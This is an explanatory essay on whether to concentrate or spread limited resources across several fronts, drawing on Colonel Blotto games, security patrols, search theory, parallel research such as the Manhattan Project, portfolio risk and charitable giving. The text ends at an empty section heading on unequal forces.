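# Concentrating or Spreading Limited Resources Across Several Fronts Under Uncertainty

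## The question and the concepts it needs

Someone who has several places to protect, contest or develop, but too few resources to serve them all well, must choose whether to concentrate those resources or spread them. The resources may be troops, inspectors, working hours or money. Concentrating them in one place leaves nothing for the others, while spreading them may leave every place with too little. Uncertainty makes the choice hard because the need may arise anywhere, and in many cases an opponent is looking for the weakest place.

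Ukraine's air defence in 2026 is a military case. The American Patriot is the only system in Ukrainian service that can intercept Russia's Iskander-M ballistic missiles, and Ukraine has too few batteries to shield every city, according to AP's *Why Russia’s ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). Most other defences cannot replace a battery that is absent or out of missiles. Russia chooses the targets, and on one night it fired 70 missiles and waves of drones at Kyiv and 12 other regions, according to Defense News' *Ukraine is building a patchwork antiballistic defense, one stopgap at a time* (2026). Ukrainian crews shot down 39 of 48 cruise missiles but only five ballistic ones.

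Police at Los Angeles International Airport have a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. They can put checkpoints on the roads to particular terminals and send bomb-sniffing dogs to patrol inside, but they cannot cover everything at once (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*). Someone planning an attack can watch the airport for weeks before choosing a terminal.

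Research funders face the choice without an enemy. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers on whether to give large sums to a few scientists or smaller sums to many. The main argument for large grants is critical mass, since small grants cannot pay for some equipment and teams. But most of the studies that measured results found that performance levelled off or rose more slowly once grants passed a certain size, which varied by field and country. Funders also struggle to identify the best proposals. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, cite an analysis of American medical grants in which reviewers' scores predicted almost nothing between the top 2% and the top 20% of proposals, where the funding cutoff usually falls.

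Military writers' standard answer is to concentrate. The Prussian king Frederick the Great, in *Military Instruction to Generals*, called it an ancient maxim that "he who divides his force will be beaten in detail", that is, piece by piece. The Prussian theorist Clausewitz, in *On War*, made concentration the norm and required a reason for every exception. But an army that concentrates leaves other places undefended, and the opponent may strike there. Frederick recommended exploiting this by camping where an army threatens three or four fortresses at once. If the enemy garrisons them all, his force is weak everywhere, and if he garrisons one, the army besieges the least defended of the rest. Sun Tzu, in *Art of War*, gave the same advice much earlier, saying that an army should hide where it means to fight so that the enemy must prepare in many places. Both writers were advising the side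 that keeps its plans hidden, and the maxim alone gives little help to a defender who has to hold several places.

### Splitting and randomised concentration

A *front* is any place, target, project or risk that can receive part of a limited resource. Game theorists usually call it a "battlefield". An *allocation* is one complete division of the budget among the fronts. With a budget of 6 and three fronts, (4,1,1) and (2,2,2) are both allocations. *Splitting*, or dispersal, gives all or most fronts a share within one allocation. *Concentration* gives most or all of the budget to one or a few fronts. *Randomised concentration* does the same but chooses those fronts at random, so that an opponent cannot predict them.

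People use the word "hedging" for both splitting and randomised concentration. Police with six officers and three terminals to protect can post two officers at each terminal every day, or roll a die each morning and send all six to one terminal. Each terminal gets two officers a day on average either way, but the protection can be very different. The difference depends on *returns*, meaning how much protection each additional officer adds.

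If returns diminish, each further officer at a terminal adds less than the one before. Two officers might catch an attacker 50% of the time and six officers 90%. Splitting stops 50% of attacks, while the die roll stops a third of 90%, or 30%. If returns increase, because a proper search needs many officers, each further officer adds more than the one before. Two officers might catch an attacker 10% of the time and six still 90%. Splitting stops 10% of attacks, and the die roll again stops 30%.

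Let p(x) be the probability that x units stop an attack on a front, with p(0) = 0, and suppose a defender has B units to allocate across n fronts. Splitting them evenly stops an attack with probability p(B/n). Putting them all on one front, chosen uniformly at random, stops it with probability p(B)/n. The even split is better if returns diminish, concentrating is better if returns increase, and the two are equal if every unit adds the same amount.

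Randomised concentration also depends on secrecy. An attacker who learns the result of the morning's die roll can go to a terminal with no officers. An even split, with two officers at every terminal, protects just as well after the rota leaks as before.

### Chance, rivals and observers

Uncertainty about where the resource will be needed can come from chance. Storms, breakdowns and the hidden merits of research proposals do not change in response to the allocation. A planner may not know the probabilities, but no opponent is trying to defeat the plan. Lotteries can still be useful when there is no opponent to keep guessing. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss partial lotteries for grants as a response to unreliable reviewing. Such a lottery spares reviewers from making distinctions they cannot make.

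Uncertainty can also come from an opponent who chooses at the same time, as when two armies move overnight or two parties book advertising before seeing each other's plans. Each side has to reason about what the other is likely to do, knowing that the other is doing the same.

The opponent may instead see the defence before choosing, and whether randomising can help depends on how much he sees. Someone who has watched an airport for a month may know that police visit his preferred terminal on one day in three, but not whether they will come today. If he has an informant in the police station, he knows today's allocation, and randomising is useless against him.

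Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) showed in *Nature plays with dice* that the advice can reverse when the threat comes from an adversary instead of chance, even if nothing else changes. They assumed that each unit of protection does as much good as the last. The best policy against chance concentrates the resource on the priority sites where it has most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing protection proportionally.

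An invented example shows the reversal. Two sites would lose 10 and 8 if hit, and a planner has four units of protection, each of which cuts the loss at its site by 1. If a storm will hit one site and is twice as likely to hit the larger, the planner minimizes the expected loss by putting all four units there. That loss is ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 8, or about 6.7. But a saboteur who saw this allocation would attack the smaller site and destroy 8. Putting three units at the larger site and one at the smaller limits the loss to 7 wherever the saboteur attacks. This second allocation is slightly worse against the storm, with an expected loss of 7.

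Being observed can be an advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a small game in which the first player chooses between two actions, *a* and *b*, and the second between *c* and *d*. Action *a* always gives the first player 1 more than *b* does (1 instead of 0 against *c*, and 3 instead of 2 against *d*). When both move at once, the first player therefore plays *a*, the second does best with *c*, and the first player gets 1. If the first player instead commits publicly to tossing a coin between *a* and *b*, the second player does equally well with *c* or *d*. Making *b* slightly more likely makes *d* strictly better for the second player, who then plays it, and the first player averages about 2.5. A deterrent patrol is also a visible commitment meant to change an opponent's behaviour.

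### How fronts are won

Kovenock and Roberson (2010) survey this family of games in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* and describe two standard rules for deciding who wins a front. Under the *winner-take-all rule*, the side with more resources on a front is certain to win it. This rule suits contests that a small edge decides. Under the *lottery rule*, each side's probability of winning equals its share of the resources on that front, so a side with 3 units against 2 has a three-in-five chance of winning. This rule suits contests in which luck plays a large part.

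They also point out when allocation becomes a problem. If a player's gains and costs each simply add up across fronts, the player can treat each front as a separate contest. A fixed budget links the fronts, because a unit sent to one can't be used on another. An aim that depends on the whole pattern of wins also links them. For example, one side may need to win a majority of the fronts. In a *weakest-link system*, the defender has to hold every front, while the attacker needs to win only one.

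In the oldest game of this kind, both sides secretly divide fixed budgets under the winner-take-all rule. The mathematician Émile Borel introduced it in 1921, and it later became known as the *Colonel Blotto game*. Its general solution takes a long time to explain, but a very small version contains the main difficulty.

### Six units and three fronts

Each side has 6 units and divides them, in whole numbers, among three fronts. The side with more units on a front wins it, equal numbers leave it tied, and whoever wins more fronts wins the game. Three allocations are enough to cause trouble:

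| Match | Front 1 | Front 2 | Front 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3,0) against (2,2,2) | 3 beats 2 | 3 beats 2 | 0 loses to 2 | (3,3,0) wins, 2–1 |
| (2,2,2) against (4,1,1) | 2 loses to 4 | 2 beats 1 | 2 beats 1 | (2,2,2) wins, 2–1 |
| (4,1,1) against (3,3,0) | 4 beats 3 | 1 loses to 3 | 1 beats 0 | (4,1,1) wins, 2–1 |

The three allocations beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Massing on two fronts beats an even split, massing on one front with a token presence elsewhere beats massing on two, and the even split beats massing on one.

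Every fixed allocation loses to an opponent who knows it. A side's largest share is at least 2 units, so its other two shares add up to at most 4. The opponent can ignore the largest share and outbid each of the other two by one unit. This takes at most 6 units and wins two of the three fronts. The theory therefore has each side choose its allocation at random.

A *pure strategy* is one fixed allocation. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over allocations. The player sets the odds, and a random draw picks the allocation. To avoid a predictable pattern, the draw has to vary which front gets each share as well as the sizes of the shares. Suppose a player picks one of the three allocations in the table with equal odds, always keeping the fronts in the order shown. An opponent who plays (0,4,2) beats (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) and draws with (2,2,2). The player has varied the sizes of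 the shares, but the first front always gets the largest share or ties for it.

A better mixture, a form of randomised concentration, always divides the force into 4, 2 and 0 and chooses among the six possible orders with equal odds. Against (3,3,0), two of the six orders win, two lose and two draw. Wins and losses also balance against every other allocation except (6,0,0), against which the mixture wins a third of the time and never loses. An opponent who knows the shares and the odds still cannot do better than break even on average, but if he learns which order was drawn, he can win every time.

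The game is *zero-sum*: whatever one side gains, the other loses. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, shuffling 4, 2 and 0 secures an average of at least 0 whatever the opponent does. No strategy can secure more, because the opponent has the same six units and could shuffle them in the same way. The highest average a side can secure is the *guaranteed value* of the game. If both sides shuffle, neither gains by changing its own strategy, and a pair of strategies with this property is an *equilibrium*. In finite two-player zero-sum games, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, the equilibrium strategies are also the ones that secure the guaranteed value, and a side loses nothing by announcing its odds in advance. When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, as in their game with the coin toss, the two kinds of strategy can differ.

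With the same 6 units, three fronts and majority aim, neither side needs to randomize its allocation if the lottery rule decides each front. An allocation of (2,2,2) against (3,3,0) is certain to win the third front and has a 40% chance on each of the others. It needs only one of those, so it wins the game with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Under the winner-take-all rule it always lost this match. Against (4,1,1) it wins about 59% of the time, and no whole-number allocation has better than an even chance against it. Both sides can therefore announce (2,2,2), and neither has a reason to change. Kovenock and Roberson find the same contrast in larger games, where winner-take-all contests generally require mixed strategies and lottery contests generally have a pure-strategy equilibrium, though some aims produce exceptions.

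A large enough advantage in resources also makes secrecy unnecessary. With three fronts, a side needs more than three times its opponent's budget to place more on each front than the opponent has in total. *Generalized Colonel Blotto Game* (2017) cites a proof that with unequal budgets and n fronts, no equilibrium in pure strategies exists when the stronger side has less than n times the weaker side's resources.

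### What theory, experiments and records can show

These proofs establish what an allocation guarantees only for a given rule for winning a front, given budgets and given assumptions about what the opponent can see. They cannot establish whether an airport or a missile campaign is closer to the winner-take-all rule or to the lottery rule, and the six-unit game shows how much can depend on which rule applies.

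Laboratory experiments can fix the rule and the budgets exactly, so they can show whether people find the strategies that theory recommends and, if not, what they do instead. However, their subjects usually play for small sums, against strangers, after a few minutes of instruction. Patrol trials and battle records involve real opponents with a great deal at stake, and only they can show whether a method still works with tired officers, bad maps and informants. But they cannot show how another allocation would have done on the same day, and they omit attacks that a patrol deterred and battles that never happened because every pass was guarded.

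## Theory: dividing effort when no opponent responds

When no opponent responds, as in the search for a lost aircraft, a planner can choose one allocation and publish it. The planner must still estimate what each additional unit of effort would achieve on each front, and decide how to act when those estimates are poor.

### Equal marginal gains

The *marginal gain* on a front is what one more unit would add there. Suppose a health agency has four nurses to divide between two clinics. Successive nurses would treat 10, 6, 3 and 1 extra patients an hour at the first clinic, and 7, 5, 4 and 2 at the second. The agency can place the nurses one at a time, always where the next one adds most. The placements then alternate between the clinics, starting with the first, until each has two nurses. Together they treat 28 patients an hour, more than under any other division.

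The same reasoning works for money or hours, which a planner can divide finely. Let fᵢ(xᵢ) be the benefit from putting xᵢ units on front i. If returns diminish everywhere, the best allocation gives every funded front the same marginal gain, fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ, and leaves out any front whose first unit would add less than λ. If one funded front had a higher marginal gain than another, moving a little money to it from the other would raise the total benefit. The fronts may receive very different amounts, because the rule equalizes only the gain from the next unit.

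The rule of equalizing marginal gains fails when returns increase. Suppose two identical projects each produce the square of what they receive, and the budget is 10. An even split equalizes the marginal gains but produces 25 + 25 = 50, the lowest total of any way to divide the budget. Putting everything into one project produces 100. A planner facing increasing returns has to compare whole allocations, because comparing only the gains from the next unit can lead to a worse result.

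On many fronts, effort achieves little until it reaches a threshold, after which returns diminish. Suppose a research team with fewer than three scientists achieves nothing, a team of three achieves 10, and each further member adds 1 or 2. A director with nine scientists and five problems should form three teams of three, for a total of 30, and leave two problems alone. Spreading the scientists over all five problems would leave at most two teams big enough to achieve anything, and a single team of nine would achieve at most 22. The debate over whether research grants should be large or small is partly about whether typical grants fall below such a threshold.

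### Searching for a lost object

The American mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out a classic application in 1946, when he wrote up the US Navy's wartime studies of search. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) sets out the derivation. A ship or aircraft detects objects within a strip of width W along a track of length L, so it sweeps an area WL. The coverage is this area divided by the area A of the region, x = WL/A. A searcher who never crossed the same water twice would be certain to find the object at a coverage of 1. But navigation errors make every real search partly random, so Koopman assumed a random path.

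If that path is divided into N short pieces, each has a probability of about x/N of finding the object. All of them miss it with probability (1 − x/N)ᴺ, which approaches e⁻ˣ as the pieces get shorter, so the chance of detection is 1 − e⁻ˣ. A search with a coverage of 1 finds the object 63% of the time, and one with a coverage of 2 finds it 86% of the time. Returns diminish because the track increasingly crosses water already searched.

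Now suppose the object is in one of two areas of equal size, with probability 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and the searcher has a total coverage of 2 to divide. The chance of success is

0.7(1 − e^(−x₁)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−x₂)), where x₁ + x₂ = 2.

The marginal gain is 0.7e^(−x₁) in the first area and 0.3e^(−x₂) in the second. At the start these are 0.7 and 0.3, so all effort goes to the first area until its marginal gain falls to 0.3. This happens when e^(−x₁) = 3/7, or x₁ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Half of the remaining 1.15 then goes to each area, which gives totals of about 1.42 and 0.58.

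| Allocation | Found if in first area | Found if in second area | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman's rule (1.42, 0.58) | 76% | 44% | 66% |
| Even split (1, 1) | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| First area only (2, 0) | 86% | 0% | 61% |

A searcher with a budget below 0.85 should ignore the second area, even though the object has a 30% chance of being there. With a larger budget, the first area always gets 0.85 more than the second, so the split becomes proportionally more even as the budget grows. With a budget of 10, the first area gets about 5.4 and the second about 4.6.

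If the search has failed by the switch at 0.85, the object is equally likely to be in either area. A searcher who follows the rule therefore doesn't need to know the total budget in advance. As Engler reports, Koopman showed that if a search fails and more effort becomes available, the best use of the extra effort gives each area the same total it would have received if the searcher had known the full budget from the start.

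If the areas differ in size, the searcher compares probability per unit of area, so it can be best to search a small region with a 30% chance before a vast one with a 70% chance. Regions whose probability density is below a threshold get no effort, and the threshold falls as the budget grows. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended the method to detection functions other than the exponential, which does not fit mineral and oil prospecting. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, had already framed the underlying problem as dividing limited effort between any two related tasks.

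These results depend on the searcher's own probability estimates of 0.7 and 0.3. *On the true detection probability* (2023) points out that the rule maximizes a subjective chance of success, whereas the true chance depends on where the object is and how much effort is spent there. If the object is in the second area, the "optimal" plan in the table finds it only 44% of the time, and an even split would have done better. This matters less with enough effort, since *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) proves that the plan's true detection probability approaches one in the limit. In the two-area example, Koopman's allocation still beats the even split as long as the first area's true probability is above about 60%, so the estimates can be fairly wrong without doing harm.

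### Parallel research paths

Research projects usually have cheap early stages and expensive late ones, which gives funders another reason to spread their money at first. The economist Richard Nelson illustrated this in 1961 with a hypothetical fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) re-examines his example. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force completes a good design if it has one and a poor one otherwise.

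With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes built at once, the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. The second prototype helps only if the first design is poor and the second is good, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. In that case it saves $50 million, so it saves $12 million on average, which is more than the $10 million it costs to build. A third prototype would save an average of only $7.2 million in development costs, less than its own $10 million cost. But it would also save about four months on average, so it is worth building if the air force values each month at $1 million, as Nelson assumed. A fourth would not be worth building even at that value. The number of prototypes thus follows the same marginal rule as the allocation of nurses and search effort.

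Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper plan, in which the air force builds one prototype and starts another only if the first design turns out poor. With up to three attempts, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building two prototypes at once costs $7.6 million more than this plan and saves about 15 months. The main benefit of parallel work is therefore speed, and how much of it to do depends on the value of having the finished product sooner.

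A mixture of the two plans often does better than either. Scherer modelled experiments that cost $1,000 each and have a 1% chance of success, with a success worth $25,000 a year for about two decades. If all the experiments ran in the first year, the most profitable number was 108, which gave a 66% chance of at least one success. Allowing a second batch, to run only if the first failed, raised the maximum number to 174 and the chance of success to 83%, and substantially increased profits. Third and fourth batches added little. In this model, the results of earlier experiments didn't help researchers choose later ones. Waiting becomes more valuable when failures do help with that choice, but there is more reason to run projects together when they can help one another as they proceed.

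Starting many paths and cutting most of them makes sense when an early test is cheap compared with full development and reveals much about which path is best. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, adds that the case is strongest when the advance sought is large and nobody can tell which approach will work. The planner must also be willing to stop the weaker paths. If every prototype went on to full development, the two-path plan in Nelson's example would cost $180 million instead of $88 million.

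How much a second project adds depends on whether it would fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose each of two projects has a 40% chance of success and society needs only one to work. If their outcomes are independent, at least one succeeds 64% of the time. If both depend on the same assumption and always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 40% and the second project adds nothing. If only one of several approaches can be right, so the two projects can't both succeed, the chance rises to 80%.

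In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) analyse this problem for research in which only the best result is useful. They conclude that parallel projects need not be wasteful, unless increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefit of variety. They also find that competing firms tend to choose projects that are too similar. If a firm tries an unusual approach and fails, its rival is more likely to succeed than if their approaches had been similar. Society benefits from this but the firm does not, so the firm has too little reason to bear the extra cost of an unusual approach. The result comes from a model with two symmetric firms in which the winner takes the whole reward, but it suggests that a single funder can improve matters by paying for approaches that competitors neglect.

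### Several routes to the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of parallel research. It needed either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which nobody had yet made in quantity. Expert opinion was a poor basis for choosing among the ways of producing them. In July 1941 the British MAUD Committee recommended separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which the lighter atoms pass more easily through a porous barrier. According to the US Department of Energy, the committee dismissed plutonium production, centrifuges, thermal diffusion and electromagnetic separation.

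The Americans kept more options open. On 23 May 1942 the programme's leaders reviewed gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, electromagnetic separation and plutonium-producing reactors. They could not tell which was most promising and recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, had warned in a letter that anyone who discarded a method at that stage might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). That autumn a committee considered relying on the electromagnetic method alone, but Conant talked it out of this, according to Atomic Archive. In November the leaders cancelled the centrifuge and took the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants.

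By the spring of 1944, every remaining route was in trouble. Neither uranium method was producing sufficiently pure material. Reactor-made plutonium had a spontaneous fission rate five times higher than that of earlier samples. This ruled out the planned "gun" bomb, because the plutonium would begin to react before the gun could bring its two pieces together. As Lenfle points out, the project had a fissile material and a bomb design, but the two could not be used together.

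Two neglected options rescued the project. A small group at the Los Alamos laboratory had been studying implosion, a design that compresses plutonium with explosives, as a backup. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized most of the laboratory around that work in two weeks. He also suggested reviving thermal diffusion, which could not enrich uranium far enough by itself but could supply slightly enriched material to the other plants. The uranium eventually passed through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in turn. Both bomb designs worked, and the United States used the uranium one against Hiroshima and the plutonium one against Nagasaki.

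Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total cost through 1945 at $1.89 billion, including $512 million for the gaseous diffusion plant, $478 million for the electromagnetic plant and $390 million for the plutonium works. The thermal diffusion plant cost only $16 million.

Nelson's model treats research paths as competitors, from which a manager eventually picks a winner. Lenfle points out that the Manhattan Project's managers also added a path late and combined rival methods into one production line, so it was worth keeping some knowledge of inferior methods even when none of them could have won alone. The uranium and plutonium routes also had different weaknesses, so plutonium's spontaneous fission did not affect the uranium bomb. But the case can't show how often parallel programmes are worth their cost, because it comes from a wartime programme with plentiful money and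 very little time, and historians chose it because it succeeded.

### Hedging against a bad result

The air force in Nelson's example cared only about the average result. Another planner may accept a somewhat worse average to avoid a very bad result. Economists call this *risk aversion*, and it is a reason to split effort even when returns do not diminish.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, describes an extreme hypothetical case in which a fatal disease, x-pox, has infected an entire community. One of two treatments cures it, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everybody or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the community is certain to save half. If the two treatments are equally likely to work, both plans save half the community on average, so someone who cares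 only about the expected number of lives saved is indifferent between them, but someone who especially fears the death of the whole community will split the treatments.

In x-pox, one treatment works exactly when the other fails. Most projects are less neatly matched, and the economist Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how to account for this in choosing investments. Suppose each of two projects has returns proportional to the money spent on it, with variance σ² if it receives the whole budget, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the first receives a share s, the variance of the total is

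σ²[s² + (1 − s)² + 2ρs(1 − s)].

With an even split, the variance is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Splitting halves the variance if the projects are independent, removes it if they move in exactly opposite directions, and leaves it unchanged if they move exactly together. With n projects that all have correlation ρ with one another, the variance is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], which never falls below ρσ². If the correlation is 0.3, ten projects still have 61% of the standard deviation of a single one, and a thousand have 55%. Spreading effort across many projects may therefore offer little protection if they share a weakness, as several AI safety techniques might.

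Splitting lowers the expected return if one project is better on average. Suppose the planner values an allocation at its expected return minus k/2 times its variance, where k measures aversion to risk. If the projects are independent, with expected returns m₁ and m₂ and the same variance σ², the best share for the first is ½ + (m₁ − m₂)/(2kσ²), up to a maximum of 1. A very risk-averse planner therefore stays close to an even split, while one who hardly minds risk puts everything into the better project, even if its advantage is small.

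In 1967 the economist William Brainard applied similar reasoning to economic policy. A government may know that tax cuts and lower interest rates both raise output, but not by how much. The more it uses either policy, the more the uncertainty about that policy's effect matters. Brainard showed that using several policies moderately is generally better than relying on one, even when one alone would reach the target on average.

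### Splitting without probabilities

Calculating a variance requires probabilities, but a planner trying something new may know only the best and worst possible outcomes. Manski proposes that such a planner minimize the greatest possible *regret*, the shortfall from what the best choice in hindsight would have achieved.

Suppose a known treatment is worth a to each patient. A new one is worth at least L and at most U, with a somewhere between them. Let s be the share of patients who receive the new treatment. If it turns out as good as possible, the planner regrets the patients who did not get it, and the shortfall is (1 − s)(U − a). If it turns out as bad as possible, the shortfall is s(a − L). Raising s reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

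(1 − s)(U − a) = s(a − L), which gives s = (U − a)/(U − L).

With a = 0.5, L = 0.2 and U = 0.9, 57% of the patients (0.4/0.7) get the new treatment. The worst possible regret is then about 0.17, compared with 0.4 if nobody gets the new treatment and 0.3 if everybody does. A more cautious planner, who looked only at the worst possible outcome, would give everyone the known treatment, however promising the new one was.

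Splitting also produces information. Manski describes a school district where students complete 2.7 years of high school on average within four years, and where the average under a new preparatory programme could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Using the formula, the district first assigns 32.5% of students to the programme. A year later, 90% of them have completed a grade, so the programme's average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9 years, and the share for the next group rises to 40%. In Manski's invented data, the share then rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, once the programme's average turns out to be 3.1 years. Each group gets the best split for what the district knows at the time, rather than a worse one for the sake of later students.

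Bayesian decision theorists object that the planner should form probabilities anyway, even rough ones. If the new treatment's expected value is m, giving it to a share s yields an average of sm + (1 − s)a. This is linear in s, so the best choice is to give the new treatment to everyone or to no one. In the example, someone who thinks every value between 0.2 and 0.9 is equally likely has m = 0.55, which is above a = 0.5, and should give everyone the new treatment. Manski accepts this analysis. A Bayesian who cares only about the average will nearly always choose one treatment for everybody, but one with a nonlinear measure of welfare, such as a risk-averse planner, may split people between the two.

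The objection has merit because the minimax-regret share depends only on the two extremes, however unlikely they are. If a planner lowers the new treatment's worst possible value from 0.2 to 0, the share who receive it falls from 57% to 44%, even if nobody thinks so bad a result is probable. But the Bayesian answer also depends heavily on the treatment's expected value, which the planner may have little basis for estimating. The planner gives everyone the new treatment if that value is 0.51 and nobody if it is 0.49. In the example with m = 0.55, the split loses little by Bayesian standards, yielding an average of about 0.53 instead of 0.55. The minimax-regret split is easiest to defend when the probabilities are little more than guesses and the planner can learn from the results.

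Splitting must also be practical. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) excludes cases with large fixed costs, which are a form of increasing returns, and cases where people object morally to treating similar people differently. A government also cannot confine the effects of a carbon policy to half the population, since everyone shares one climate.

### One charity or several

In *Giving your all* (1997), the economist Steven Landsburg applied the marginal rule to private giving. He argued that people who give modest sums and care only about how much good they do should give everything to one charity. The blog post *Charitable Diversity* (2007) quotes his comparison with investing. Someone who buys shares in Microsoft has made real progress towards owning some technology stocks and can move on to another goal, but someone who gives $100 to fight hunger leaves the problem almost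 exactly as large as before. If fighting hunger was the best use of the first $100, it is therefore also the best use of the next.

*The one charity theorem* puts this in mathematical form. Let u be the total good that results from gifts to several charities. When the gifts are small, u is very close to its value without them plus the sum of each gift times that charity's marginal gain. Giving everything to the charity with the largest marginal gain maximizes this sum. A small donor is like a searcher whose budget is far below 0.85, too small to make a second area worth visiting.

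The argument fails for large budgets. Suppose two charities each spend $100 million a year, the first does 1% more good with an extra dollar, and the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a charity's budget. The first charity remains the better choice until it has received about another $1 million. Someone with $1,000 should give it all there, while a foundation with $50 million should fund both. *Philanthropic diversification* makes the same exception for very large gifts and for gifts to very small charities. Small donors who all follow the same recommendation can together give as much as a foundation, so each needs to know roughly what the others are giving.

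Charities might also achieve more together than apart, as when one supplies vaccines and another supplies the refrigerators to store them. A commenter on *On charities and linear utility* replies that this rarely matters to individual donors, because giving $5,000 to each of two charities is very unlikely to do substantially more good than giving $10,000 to the best one. That seems right for donors to large organizations, because a large vaccine charity can buy refrigerators itself.

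Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, attacks a different premise of Landsburg's calculation, that the total is fixed. People may give more when several causes appeal to them. If a second cause draws money they would otherwise have spent on holidays, the gift does additional good even if the first charity would have used the money better. This is a good reason for fundraisers to offer people a choice, but it does not show that someone who has already decided how much to give should divide it.

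Many donors spread their gifts because, they say, they aren't sure which charity is best, but uncertainty alone is no reason to spread for a donor who maximizes expected good. That donor can give everything to the charity with the highest expected marginal gain. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* supports spreading under a different criterion, which is to maximize the lowest expected value that the donor considers possible. An even split comes close to doing this if the options are all highly and similarly uncertain. This is the same disagreement as the one between Manski and the Bayesians, and the answer depends on whether the donor trusts rough probabilities.

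Risk aversion gives a small donor little reason to split a gift. A donor may be averse to risk in the total number of lives that all the world's charities save, but a gift of $1,000 changes that total so little that choosing the charity with the highest expected gain is still almost exactly optimal. A donor who splits to avoid the chance that a personal gift will achieve nothing cares about something besides the total good. Landsburg's description of such donors as pursuing their own satisfaction is harsh, but it correctly identifies where they depart from his assumption that donors care only about the total good.

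The choice is harder when donors are unsure which worldview is right. They may not know how much animal suffering counts compared with human suffering, or how much the interests of future generations count compared with those of people alive today. If they can put all these on one scale and assign probabilities to the answers, Landsburg's argument still applies. But the entire budget may then go to one worldview merely because its numbers are larger. Donors who doubt that any common scale exists may prefer to give each worldview they find plausible a share of the budget, which some philanthropists call worldview diversification. The marginal rule cannot set the sizes of those shares, because it requires gains measured in the same units. It still applies within each share, so a small donor who divides a budget between animals and people would choose one charity for each.

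## Theory: two sides allocating in secret

The rule of equal marginal gains stops working when an opponent is allocating at the same time. The gain from adding one more soldier to a front then depends on how many the opponent has sent there, which the opponent is trying to hide. The Colonel Blotto game is the simplest model of this problem.

### The game and its early solutions

In the standard version, two sides with budgets A and B, where A ≤ B, compete over n fronts. The weaker side chooses amounts a₁, …, aₙ that add up to at most A, and the stronger side chooses b₁, …, bₙ that add up to at most B. The winner-take-all rule decides each front, and each side tries to maximize the total value of the fronts it wins. Because the fronts' combined value is fixed, the game is zero-sum. The survey *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives this definition for control engineers,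 who face the same problem when they divide sensors among the parts of an industrial network.

The six-unit game described earlier counted only which side won more fronts. Scoring by the number of fronts won would make almost no difference with three fronts and equal forces because, ties aside, one side always wins two fronts and the other wins one.

Paarporn and Marden credit Borel with solving the game in 1921 for equal budgets and three equal fronts, but Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, dates that solution to a 1938 work by Borel and Jean Ville. The name "Colonel Blotto" comes from *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (1950), a memorandum that Gross and Wagner wrote at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force. In it, Gross and Wagner solved every game with two fronts.

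Suppose a general with six battalions and an enemy with four fight over two equally valuable passes. Under Gross and Wagner's method, the general chooses with equal odds among the splits (1,5), (3,3) and (5,1), and the enemy chooses with equal odds among (0,4), (2,2) and (4,0). The general then wins both passes a third of the time and one pass the rest of the time.

Gross and Wagner found a geometric solution for three equal fronts and equal forces. It uses an equilateral triangle, with one side for each front, and a hemisphere over the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. A player picks a random point on the hemisphere's surface, drops it straight down onto the triangle, and sends each front an amount proportional to the point's distance from that front's side. The three distances have the same total wherever the point lands, so the allocation always uses the whole budget. Slices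 of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, so every distance from zero up to the circle's diameter is equally likely. Each front therefore receives an amount drawn uniformly between zero and two-thirds of the budget. Randomly assigning 4, 2 and 0 units to the fronts, the solution to the six-unit game, is a whole-number version of the same strategy.

Gross and Wagner found many other solutions for three equal fronts, including one based on hexagons and a series that looked like snowflakes. In all of them, the amount sent to each front was uniformly distributed. They suspected that every solution had this property but could not prove it.

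### Unequal forces on many fronts

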